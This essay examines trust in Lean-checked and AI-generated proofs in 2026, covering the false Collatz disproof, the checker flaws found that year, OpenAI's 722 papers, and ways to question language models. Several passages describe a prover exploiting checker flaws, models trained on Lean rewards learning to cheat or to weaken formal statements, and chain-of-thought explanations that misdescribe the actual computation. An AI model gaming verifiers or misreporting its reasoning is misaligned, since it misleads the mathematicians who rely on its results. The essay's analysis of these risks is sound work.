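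Kumar seems to have intended the false disproof as a demonstration. He co-wrote Candle, a proof checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness, and he used the disproof to help launch a company that relies on Candle. Breitner may have had this in mind when he wrote that he had seen only "publicity stunts" in which someone made an AI agent look sneaky. The episode shows that a person with a capable model could get a false proof past two checkers, but it isn't evidence that AI models cheat unasked.

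### One proof and two flaws

Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in a different programming language from the official kernel. Nanoda performed the check that the kernel skipped, but it skipped a different one. Kumar's proof passed both because nanoda wrongly accepted the part that the kernel never examined.

Jeremy Chen had already reported the flaw in nanoda, and a fix was available about a week before Gopinathan's report. A slightly older version of nanoda accepted the disproof. Anyone who had updated nanoda that week could have used it to reject Kumar's proof on the day he published it.

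Two unrelated flaws came to light so close together that the timing is a bit suspicious. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that his AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that models had become strong enough to find such flaws. So Kumar, who published the proof, didn't know exactly how his model had come to exploit nanoda's weakness.

People often justify a second checker by multiplying error rates. If each checker passes one bad proof in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, only one bad proof in a million will pass both. Independence here means that a bad proof that gets past one checker is no more likely than any other bad proof to get past the second. That may be nearly true of honest mistakes, but it isn't true of a proof that someone has designed to pass both checkers, even if the checkers' flaws are unrelated, as those in the kernel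 and nanoda were.

Suppose 1% of claims to have settled a famous conjecture are correct. If the two checkers' mistakes were independent, a reader could be 99.99% confident in a claim that passed both. Now suppose one false claim in 100 comes from someone who knows a flaw in each checker. Those claims always pass, so the reader's confidence should drop to about 50%. A third checker with the same error rate would raise it to about 99.9%, provided the people making those claims didn't know how to fool that one too.

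Checkers can also fail together for more ordinary reasons. Lean4lean had the same flaw as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the code. In August the developers fixed another flaw in the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports that nanoda had accepted the same bogus proof as the kernel. Lean4lean was probably unaffected.

Checkers may also share other people's code. Some of Lean's official Linux releases used an old version of GMP, the arithmetic library whose primality test had failed on deliberately chosen numbers in 2018. Other bugs in that version could, in rare cases, make Lean accept a false statement. A checker that doesn't use GMP would catch these mistakes, but one that uses the same version might repeat them.

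### Many attempts, or one good search

Suppose a check passes 1 bad proof in 100, and a prover submits 100 bad proofs that each have an independent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 300 bad proofs, it is about 95%.

This makes a large difference to a reader who sees only the proof that passed. Suppose that 1% of the prover's claims are true, and that a true claim always passes. If the prover gets one attempt at each claim, the reader should be about 50% confident in a claim that passes. If it can make up to 100 attempts, her confidence should be only about 1.6%, because most false claims also pass. The proof she sees may be the same in both cases, so she needs to find out how many other attempts failed before she can tell how confident to be.

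Real proof checkers are much better than this at catching ordinary mistakes. If one mistaken proof in a billion got through, a prover who submitted them blindly would need about 700 million attempts to have an even chance of getting one accepted. The attempts probably wouldn't be independent, since a checker that rejects a certain kind of mistake once will generally reject it every time.

A prover that searches for flaws can do far better by reading the checker's source code, looking for a mistake, and building a proof around it. The checker is public, so the prover can test its ideas in private and publish only the one that works. A proof checker applies the same rules every time, so it lacks the protection available in the Miller–Rabin test, where the verifier can choose new bases after seeing the number.

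So a flawed checker may not have a single false-acceptance rate. The rate could be close to zero for a careless mathematician and 100% for someone who knows a flaw like the one Kumar used. Such a person can get true and false claims accepted equally easily, so the reader still has to rely on the prover's honesty after the checker accepts a claim.

A person might search for a flaw to win publicity or a prize, while an AI model might learn to exploit one through training. If a company rewards a model whenever Lean accepts a proof, the model gets the same reward for a fake proof that Lean accepts as for a real one. If it then comes across a flaw that makes cheating easier than proving theorems, it could learn to cheat. A verifier therefore has a reason to ask how the company trained the model, even if she doesn't care how the model found a particular argument.

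On Xena, Buzzard describes two extreme reactions to AI-generated Lean proofs: that a theorem with Lean code must be correct, and that the code tells us very little, because Lean has had a flaw and AI models look for loopholes. He says the truth is "more subtle", which seems right. Acceptance by one checker is already very strong evidence if honest mistakes are the only worry, but if the prover may have been looking for flaws, the verifier also needs to know how hard it would have been to find one that works on every checker she used.

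### Other flaws found in 2026

After Gopinathan's report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to help Lean's developers look for more flaws. He found several programming mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel since July. Only two of them fixed flaws known to let a false proof past Comparator, including the one behind the Collatz disproof. Several of the others were precautions.

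Selsam later used OpenAI's internal models to find another flaw. An OpenAI agent used that flaw to make two different false proofs, but nanoda rejected both. A further flaw could appear only on computers with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

Other proof assistants have had similar problems. In 2026 a search with Claude's help found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq (formerly Coq), which Gonthier used, and none in Lean's official kernel. This is only mildly encouraging for Lean, since Hulin, Kumar and Selsam all found flaws in that kernel the same year. Paulson says that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and that for all he knows someone will discover a "monstrous" one tomorrow.

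### How much the remedies help

One could reply that people fix flaws once they are public, and that Lean's developers took only an hour. People can also correct past mistakes, because a formal proof is a file that anyone can check again, and a corrected checker will reject any published proof that relied on the flaw. Users of Zcash's Orchard couldn't do this. Even after its flaw was fixed, they had no way to find out whether anyone had already made counterfeit coins. Rechecking can also be quick. De Moura says con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

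This is a good reason to become more confident in a proof over the years. It is less helpful on the day a proof appears, because a prover who has found a flaw can keep it secret, and the verifier knows only about the flaws people have reported.

Some people suggested restricting the features of Lean that let a program send material directly to the kernel. In his postmortem, de Moura calls this misguided because an attacker could still write Lean's compiled files by hand or interfere with the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from, a standard that cryptographers also apply to their protocols.

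De Moura thinks the Collatz episode shows that independent checkers still work, because the false proof needed two separate flaws. He adds that people have to keep their checkers up to date. But Paulson compares independent checkers to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case the first one breaks down, only to find when it does that the spare doesn't work either.

Paulson also wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the new mistakes that Selsam had found. Those mistakes came from deliberate searches for flaws, and nobody was trying to pass off a false theorem. They still show that a second checker can be useful, although it isn't always enough, as the flaw that nanoda shared in August shows.

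Paulson also argues that Lean's kernel does too much. In Isabelle and some related systems, the kernel contains only a few basic rules. Developers build complicated definitions from those rules in code outside the kernel, so a mistake in that code can't lead to a contradiction. He admits that this work is like "breaking rocks", but it leaves fewer places for the sort of flaw Kumar found.

Breitner did some of this work for Lean. On 30 July he asked Claude to write a checker that would justify each step of a proof in a simpler logical system. The checker was too slow to be practical, and he abandoned it after a few weeks. But part of it became a separate tool, lean-inductive-models, which rebuilds Lean's complicated definitions from a handful of basic ones. The tool caught both false proofs that the OpenAI agent had made.

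Breitner regards verified checkers such as con-leche as "the real fix". A verified checker protects better against a prover that searches for flaws than a third or fourth unverified checker does, because it has no programming mistakes for the prover to find. The prover can still look for flaws in the compiler or the hardware.

A partly verified checker can give false comfort, though. Mario Carneiro was already working on a proof that lean4lean was correct, but the proof didn't yet cover the kind of definition that Kumar exploited, and the code that handled those definitions contained the flaw. De Moura says Carneiro would have discovered the flaw when he tried to finish the proof. Until then, hearing that people were verifying lean4lean was no reason to trust it on those definitions.

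### A bet on the next false proof

After the Collatz episode, two specialists in formal proofs publicly bet $256 on whether a more convincing fake would appear within a year. An AI model would have to generate the proof, which would have to pass Comparator. At least two experienced Lean programmers would have to spend time examining and discussing it, and people would have to take at least 48 hours to find the problem. Either a hidden flaw in Lean or a subtly incorrect formal statement would count. The loser will pay a charity of the winner's choice.

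The person betting that it will happen has worked in both cybersecurity and formal methods. He expects companies to train more models on Lean problems, and he thinks this training consistently produces models that cheat. He also suspects, but doesn't know, that some of the flaws OpenAI reported may have been found because a model was trying to cheat. As the models improve, he expects their tricks to become too subtle for experts to catch in a quick review.

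His opponent writes and reviews Lean code for Mathlib. He agrees that people will find more flaws and that AI models will try to exploit them, but he thinks Lean programmers will notice. A trick that fools the kernel usually looks odd in some other way, as Kumar's definition did when people tried to write it out or display it. Programmers can also load an exported proof into a fresh copy of Lean and examine every definition in it without running any of the prover's code.

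He worries most about a small trick in an enormous proof. A model can produce 100 million lines of code, too many for anyone to read. Programmers can search the code automatically for known warning signs, but a new trick may not show any of them.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the kind of proof this bet is about. The Lean and Mathlib communities accepted it after one day, whereas a fake would have to last two days to count for the bet. Accepting it that quickly would have been too soon in July, when the only protection against an unknown flaw was a few unverified checkers and the hope that someone would notice. By November, a fake would also have had to pass con-leche and con-ron, which is a much better reason for confidence than nobody having spotted anything strange in the code within a day.

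## OpenAI's 722 papers and the gap between a claim and what was checked

Even a flawless checker doesn't verify the claim a reader sees in ordinary words if the formal statement it checks is different. This risk was small for Alpöge's proof, because experts had already examined Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Most open problems had no formal statement that experts had examined when OpenAI released papers on hundreds of them on 6 October 2026.

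OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems, all produced by an internal AI model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%.

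OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day. Retraction Watch explains in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that a sign error had ruined an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. By 10 October, another 14 papers had needed repairs, which Leech and his co-authors call normal for research at this level.

About 42% of the main results have Lean formalisations, according to OpenAI's own repository, cited in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026). OpenAI also warns in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code, but this is only weak evidence that papers with code are more reliable, because all three withdrawals came from one error and a randomly chosen paper would have had about a 60% chance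 of lacking code.

A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main result. In his November post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard counted 290 results with code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard adds that OpenAI never said the code covered the main theorems. He thinks the company published while some of the formalisations were incomplete.

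### Claim, artefact and verdict

Eigner and colleagues distinguish three things that people often confuse when they say a computer has checked a result. The claim is what the author states in the paper, the artefact is the file the tool examines, and the verdict is what the tool reports, such as "proof accepted". Lean's verdict on the artefact is very reliable, but Lean does not compare the artefact with the claim.

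The difference can be very small. Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false only because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. His two lines of Lean still compile because a statement only has to make sense to compile, but a proof of that statement would fail to compile.

A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous, because it can make a hard problem easy. Lean gives the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers the value 0, since every expression must have some value. Suppose someone formalizes the conjecture that the smallest number with a certain property is below a million, but defines the property so strictly that no number has it. The smallest such number in Lean is then 0, and the formal statement has a one-line proof. Lean would be correct to accept that proof, but it wouldn't prove the original conjecture.

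Some of OpenAI's results leave almost no room for such mistakes. One 199-page paper proves that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. This was a major advance, though Alpöge's proof surpassed it six weeks later. The paper's formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. But as of 10 October, Leech and colleagues knew of nobody who had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. A month later Buzzard wrote that for many of the papers nobody had yet done the necessary tests systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures.

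### The Navier–Stokes paper and its code

Another mismatch concerns OpenAI's September solution to the fluid flow problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) recounts that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. Formalising and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. OpenAI published a 166-page paper and the Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared parts of the two and found that the arguments differed.

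Their first example is a lemma that limits the size of the solution to an auxiliary equation. In the paper, controlling the first m derivatives of the solution requires the first m + 4 derivatives of the input. The code requires m + 5, so its version is weaker. Both versions break the functions into waves and add up infinitely many terms, one for each pair of whole-number frequencies. The terms shrink like the third power of the frequency in the paper and like the fourth power in the code. Any power above the second makes such a sum finite, so the paper's stronger version looks right too.

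The second example comes from a proof that two solutions must be the same. The paper bounds a certain quantity using only the size of the difference between the solutions, while the bound in the code also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place. The paper also cites a fairly deep theorem about an operator, where the code uses an easier fact about the same operator.

Neither mismatch affects the main theorem. Lean checked every step from the code's own lemmas to its conclusion, so those lemmas were strong enough to prove it. Bastounis and his co-authors accept this, writing that the code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct". They argue that the written proof needs the same refereeing as any other paper because Lean hasn't checked it, but they don't claim that it is wrong.

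They illustrate the danger with a much simpler claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a bad proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate this proof into Lean, it returned one with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. A student who had written the bad proof for homework and checked it this way would wrongly conclude that she had made no mistake.

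Eigner and colleagues call an artefact statement-faithful if it establishes the author's claim, and argument-faithful if it also follows the author's reasoning. A statement-faithful artefact is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, but someone who wants to use the m + 4 lemma in her own research needs an argument-faithful one, or has to check the lemma herself. OpenAI's repository describes the code as formalising "the results presented in" the paper. Read narrowly, this means only that the main theorems match, but a reader could easily take it to mean that Lean had checked the whole paper.

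Carefully comparing a long paper with its code takes people a lot of time, but AI models can help. When Bastounis and his co-authors told GPT-6 Astra which passages to examine, it found each of the two mismatches in a little over three minutes.

They also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. The task is even harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. This rules out a perfect translator but implies little about any particular translation. Similarly, programmers can usually tell that a particular program will stop, even though they can't solve the halting problem.

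### What people still have to read

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much of a formal proof people still need to check. They studied an earlier OpenAI release, from August 2026, which contained ten results with complete Lean proofs. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the formal statements 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. Lean can check the proofs, so people need to check only the statements, which are about a quarter of 1% of the material.

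The longest statements would take an afternoon to read, but the statements contain 218 definitions of their own. Every file imports Mathlib but still defines many of the important ideas from scratch. The statement about spherical codes (ways of spreading points over a sphere) has 60 local definitions. The one about a problem in cryptography has 40, including its own version of a Turing machine.

A reader has to compare each of these with the standard definition. If each definition independently had a 1% chance of containing an unnoticed mistake, a statement with three would have about a 3% chance of being faulty, and one with 60 would have about a 45% chance. Mathlib's definitions are much safer because many people have examined them and used them in other proofs.

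Few people can do this work. According to the repository's own records, other AI agents reviewed the August formalisations. By contrast, on the day in May when OpenAI announced an earlier result, five mathematicians published a version of it that they had checked themselves.

One of the August results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which links certain infinite groups to algebras built from them. Within a day, a critic said the groups in the proof didn't meet one of the conjecture's conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI disagreed, and other people found an apparent mistake in the critique, which seemed to be machine-written. The dispute was still going four weeks later.

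Kallel and El Louadi take no side in the dispute and treat it as one that a Lean certificate can't settle. That seems wrong for this condition, because they report that the formal statement includes it and defines it in the standard way. If so, Lean has checked that the groups meet the condition, and the critic can be right only if Lean's check is wrong. It would make more sense to argue about the other 21 local definitions. One of them, for a property called (T), tests a group in fewer ways than the usual definition does. This is probably harmless here, but a specialist needs to confirm it.

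Kallel and El Louadi also argue that no machine could take over this job. To check mechanically that a formal statement matches an informal question, the machine would need a formal version of the question. Someone would then have to check that this version matches the question, and so on, until a person simply judges that it does.

The argument shows that human judgment is needed somewhere, but not that every new statement needs much of it. People examined Mathlib's definition of the zeta function once, and any number of theorems can now use it. Two mathematicians could also formalize a statement separately and have Lean check that their versions are equivalent. A mistake would then survive only if both had made it. Two AI models would be a weaker safeguard because, as Eigner and colleagues point out, they may misread a claim in the same way.

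People make these mistakes too. Kallel and El Louadi describe an example from Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. The theorem limits how densely spheres can fill a large ball, with an error term of c divided by the ball's radius. The constant c was supposed to be the same for every arrangement of spheres, but the formal version lets it depend on the arrangement. For any one arrangement, the error goes to zero as the ball grows, so the usual conclusion about density still holds.

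### When the prover also writes the statement

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's model formalised each of the August arguments itself. This makes the prover's process relevant in a new way.

Bastounis and colleagues describe the usual procedure as a loop in which the system writes a Lean proof, runs Lean, and revises the proof until Lean accepts it. If a person has already set a correct statement, the system can change only the proof, so the worst outcome is a correct proof that differs from the written one. But a system that can also revise the statement might succeed by making the problem easier. Training could encourage this, since a model rewarded whenever its code compiles gets the same reward for an easy statement as for the right one.

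Mistaken statements can account for a large share of accepted proofs even if the model never tries to cheat. Suppose a company has formal statements of 1,000 open problems. Of these, 900 are correct, 50 contain a mistake that makes them false, as in Buzzard's version of Fermat, and 50 contain a mistake that makes them easy. The model can prove a tenth of the correct statements, which is roughly the success rate that OpenAI reported in October, along with all of the easy ones and none of the false ones. The company then has 140 accepted proofs, and 50 of them, or about 36%, are about the wrong problem. That share is much higher than the 5% of original statements that were too easy, because the model proves all of those but only a tenth of the correct ones.

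If the model wrote a new statement for each of its 860 failures, with the same 5% chance of making it too easy, it would "solve" another 43 problems. About half of the accepted proofs would then be about the wrong problem, even if every checker worked perfectly. Nobody knows how often OpenAI's statements are too easy, and the real figure may be far below 5%, but a reader can't work it out from the accepted proofs alone.

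The best protection is to have someone other than the prover settle the statement before the search begins, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis. Eigner and colleagues recommend freezing the list of claims before any tool runs and recording every later change. They also suggest changing one condition in the formal statement and running the check again. If Lean still accepts the proof without a condition that ought to be essential, the statement is probably flawed.

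Buzzard makes a remark that points the other way. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem is that each one either belongs to one of several known infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. Mathlib doesn't yet define most of the sporadic groups, so the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked these definitions carefully. He says "by far the strongest evidence" that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

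This is a good argument for this theorem, though it may look circular. Mathematicians already knew that the classification was true, so a strong enough prover should be able to prove a correct version. Most mistakes in the definitions would make the theorem false. For example, if the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, had mistakenly described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list of simple groups, and no correct proof could exist.

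Suppose again that 900 of 1,000 formal statements are right, but this time all 1,000 are versions of a known theorem, and the model can prove 90% of the correct ones. If only one of the 100 wrong versions is provable, the model will produce 810 proofs of correct statements and one of a wrong statement. A proof would raise a reader's confidence in the statement from 90% to about 99.9%, whereas with the open problems above it lowered her confidence from 90% to 64%.

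So the inference works well when people already have good reason to believe the theorem and most mistakes in stating it would make it false. It works badly for a long-open problem, where it might be more likely that the proof is of an easier statement. Even for the classification, it misses some mistakes. The theorem would be trivial if one entry on the list accidentally described every finite group, and the proof would still work if the list included an extra group that isn't simple. To check for the first mistake, someone could ask another AI model to look for a short proof. If it found one, the theorem would almost certainly be misstated, because mathematicians needed thousands of pages to prove the classification.

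Axiom's proof is a real test of its definitions if the system wrote them before proving the theorem. If it instead adjusted them whenever it got stuck on the proof, some of the changes may have corrected mistakes and others may have introduced loopholes.

### Belief as a social process

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think the 722 papers have a more basic problem than mismatched statements. In 1979 the two computer scientists and their colleague Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which they read the proof, look for mistakes, simplify it, teach it and use it in their own work. The three said that people could never come to believe formal proofs of program correctness this way, because nobody would want to read them.

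*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applies the same argument to OpenAI's release, which DeMillo and Lipton call industrial pollution. Their first objection is about definitions. In 1750 Leonhard Euler stated that a solid with flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a sealed cubical hole inside it gives 4. Euler had no precise definition that excluded such shapes, and mathematicians argued for another hundred years about what the theorem should say.

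The example shows that finding the right definition is human work, but also that people can believe an incorrect theorem for a long time after reading its proof. With a checker, Euler would have had to define a solid before proving anything about it. He might have chosen a bad definition, but if it had included picture frames, his proof would have failed.

Another objection is that checking never removes the need for trust. DeMillo and Lipton recall Ken Thompson's 1984 warning that inspecting a program isn't enough if the tools used to build it are corrupt. This is true, which is one reason to run several checkers on different computers. They also say that a mathematician must trust the AI model's reasoning, but that isn't necessary if the formal statement is right and the checkers work.

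They seem close to agreeing with this near the end, where they write that no kind of evidence "should acquire epistemic authority on the basis of provenance alone" and quote Socrates asking people to agree with him only if he seems to be speaking the truth. That is an equally good reason not to believe a theorem just because OpenAI announced it and not to dismiss a checked proof just because a machine wrote it.

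DeMillo and Lipton's third objection, that an unreadable proof is useless, is about understanding rather than confidence. They also argue, more practically, that papers now take almost no effort to produce but as much as ever to read, so a company that releases 722 of them is asking mathematicians to do a lot of unpaid checking. They would prefer OpenAI to choose one result and send someone to explain it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society. A talk would be a good test of whether anyone at the company understands the proof, though Lean is a much better test of whether the steps are valid.

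The shortage of attention also affects how much confidence an unchecked paper deserves. Gusev and Bernal Neira had AI agents work on problems in science and engineering, and within weeks had more material than they could review in months. They point out that journals assume the author has checked a paper before anyone else sees it. A referee who skims parts of a paper relies on that check, which may not have happened for papers like these.

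*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) fairly concludes that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right in 1979 that acceptance is a social matter, but wrong about where the arguments would end up. With formal proofs, people argue less about whether the steps are valid and more about whether the statement is the right one. The dispute over Connes's conjecture suggests that this shift is incomplete, since some people still argue about things that Lean has already checked.

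### A mechanical sceptic

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he isn't comfortable doing so. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he describes his belief as "basically an appeal to authority". He says he won't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who argues in *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* that a proof is at heart a dialogue. A prover tries to establish a claim, and a sceptic refuses to accept it unless the argument forces her to. Both are necessary for an airtight argument. The sceptic may be a colleague who objects at a seminar, or someone the author imagines while trying to anticipate objections. Friedman thinks Lean is a mechanised version of this sceptic, but he finds its certificate an unsatisfying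 substitute for human scepticism.

One can reply that Lean still does a sceptic's work. It rejects any step that doesn't follow by its rules, whoever wrote the proof and however long it is, so a proof it accepts has no gaps for readers to fill. Human sceptics rarely ask for that much detail. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. As far as Nesterov knows, no mathematician has ever submitted an article that strictly met this definition. Authors leave out steps, and readers trust that someone could supply them.

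Friedman's phrase fits someone like Nadia, who has only read an announcement, better than someone who has read the formal statement and run the checker herself. The second person relies on a machine, but so does someone who checks Cole's multiplication on a calculator, and few people would call that an appeal to authority. Friedman's standard for knowledge is also very strict, since most mathematicians use some theorems whose proofs they have never studied, and by his standard they don't know those theorems are true.

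He is more convincing about how a sceptic helps the person she questions. He remembers his teachers challenging claims they probably didn't doubt, because answering the challenges was part of his training. He also borrows an exercise from the mathematician David Bessis. Someone who tries to imagine a straight line crossing a circle at three points will fail, and will come to see why it can cross at no more than two. Lean could confirm that limit without giving anyone that experience.

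Human sceptics also question what a claim means. If a speaker told a seminar that Fermat's Last Theorem holds for all natural numbers, someone might ask whether zero counts. Lean would apply its own definition. So even a mathematician who trusts Lean to check every step of a proof should read the statement as a sceptic would, especially if the prover also wrote the statement.

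## A person questioning a language model

Lean can check a claim only after someone has stated it formally, and people ask language models about many things that nobody has formalised. Economic theory uses a lot of mathematics, but economists don't routinely write their results in a form that a checker can read. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 an open problem about using payments to stop people from manipulating grades, and ran it in three ways. Working alone, the model produced the most polished but least verified answer. When Koren had a second AI model try to refute the first, the pair caught three of their own false claims. This was one problem run by one person, so it shows only that this can happen. But Koren also cites a 2025 benchmark on which the strongest model tested "proved" false theorems about 29% of the time.

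Someone who can't follow such an argument might ask the model how it reached its answer, but the reply may not be true.

### Explanations that don't match the process

Many models write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collect evidence that these steps often differ from the computation that produced the answer. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its internal computation found that it relied partly on something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one.

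The model's explanation misdescribed how it got the answer, but it was still a good argument because anyone can carry the one and confirm that the sum is 95.

In another experiment, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 to make its derivation end in 4. A reader who only skims such a derivation should not become more confident in the answer, because the model might well have written an equally tidy one for a wrong hint.

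Models often don't mention the hints they use. When a prompt contained a suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025. Barez and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that tests with hints can exaggerate the problem.

Looking inside the model doesn't reliably help yet. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated why Gemma-3-27B kept misreading a short function that produces random numbers. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, for instance as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. They then asked another AI model to predict the effects of many such changes and gave it three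 tools for reading the first model's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions.

### Accepting a claim after enough checks

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, leave the model's process out altogether. In their protocol, a person questions the model about its argument and checks the replies herself:

1. She fixes the claim and decides how much evidence she will require. If the model revises the claim, the review starts again.
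2. She asks for a detail, such as the records behind one entry in a table, and checks the reply.
3. If the check fails, she rejects the claim.
4. If it passes, she multiplies an evidence score, which starts at 1, by an amount that depends on how hard the check is for a false claim to pass.
5. She accepts the claim when the score reaches her threshold. If she runs out of time first, she rejects it.

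She can also ask for clarification, but the answers don't change the score.

The protocol has two error targets, which are the highest chances of error the questioner will tolerate. The target δ is for accepting a false claim, and γ is for rejecting a true claim from an honest model.

Suppose she carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, and a false claim has at most a chance q of passing a correctly performed check, whatever the model answers. In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever she makes a mistake, so its chance of passing is at most 1 − c(1 − q). Each pass divides the score by this bound, and the score must reach a threshold of 1/δ. If q is ½ and she never makes a mistake, each pass doubles the score. With δ at 1%, the threshold is 100, which takes seven passes to reach.

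The proof that this works can be read as an argument about gambling, with each check as a bet. When the claim is false, the bet is fair at best, because a pass multiplies the questioner's stake by 1/(1 − c(1 − q)) but happens with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), and a failure loses the whole stake. Her chance of ever turning 1 into 1/δ is therefore at most δ, since otherwise she would come out ahead on average, which is impossible with such bets. This limit holds even if the model adapts its answers to everything she has asked so far, so the protocol is sound in the cryptographers' sense.

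True claims need a further assumption, because even an honest model may fail to answer a fair question adequately. If it answers adequately with probability at least a each time, a true claim passes n checks with probability at least (ac)ⁿ. If a and c are both 99%, a true claim's guaranteed chance of passing ten checks is only about 82%. Each extra check therefore makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail.

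### 459 checks of a conference schedule

In Zhang and colleagues' main example, a model has written a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before questioning the model, the organiser lists all the requirements for this to be true, such as that Lee's keynote doesn't overlap with Lee's panel. Suppose there are 100. She picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with her own records. If the schedule breaks exactly one requirement, she has a 1 in 100 chance of picking that one, whatever the model answers.

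After n error-free checks, the chance that she has missed the conflict is 0.99ⁿ, so she needs 459 checks to bring it below 1%. She would have done better to check each of the 100 requirements once, which would have settled the question.

Human error increases the number of passes needed. If the organiser carries out only 90% of checks correctly, she needs 332 passes even for a false-acceptance target of 5%. If she also spends four questions out of five following up on things that look suspicious, she needs 1,663, because the follow-ups have no guaranteed chance of finding anything. There is also no useful guarantee that she will accept a correct schedule, because any mistake might lead her to reject it and the chance that she carries out all 332 checks correctly is less than one in a quadrillion.

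Random checks work badly here because the schedule can be wrong in just one place. They work much better when a single mistake affects many of the possible checks. Suppose the model outputs a matrix C as the product of two matrices, A and B (all square tables of numbers). In a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977, the person picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and separately multiplies the same list by C. If C is correct, the two results always match. If C has a wrong entry in its fifth column, for example, switching the fifth number in the list between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two results. They can therefore match for at most one of those two values, so the test catches the mistake at least half the time.

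Zhang and colleagues calculate how many checks are needed for matrices with 20 rows and columns, with targets of 5% for false acceptance and 10% for false rejection. Five checks meet both targets. Four would let too many false claims through, and with six the researchers can no longer guarantee that enough true claims pass. Multiplying the matrices directly is an exact check, but it misses the 5% target because the person is more likely to make a mistake during the long calculation. These results depend on human error rates that the researchers chose for illustration.

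Nobody has tested how reliably people would carry out checks under this protocol. An average error rate wouldn't be enough, because the limit on errors has to hold whatever the model writes, including accurate but confusingly laid out replies. So even under this protocol, the person's error rate may depend on what kind of model she is questioning. She can reduce that dependence by making the list herself and having a tool display the original records side by side.

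The guarantee covers a single review of a single claim, so a model that keeps submitting new false schedules may well get one accepted.

For many questions, no one can list everything a correct answer requires. An economist's argument might fail because of an assumption that neither she nor the model has mentioned. She may learn a lot by questioning the model, but she can't work out how likely her questions are to miss a false claim.

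### Models questioning other models

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one AI model defended an answer and another questioned it. The questioner chose what to ask and when to accept, without prescribed checks or a threshold, so the theorems don't apply. The answers were to multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and from the harder Humanity's Last Exam. The table gives the share of initial answers that the questioner accepted unchanged. The last column is the share for true answers divided by the share for false ones. Acceptance should multiply the odds that an answer is right by this ratio.

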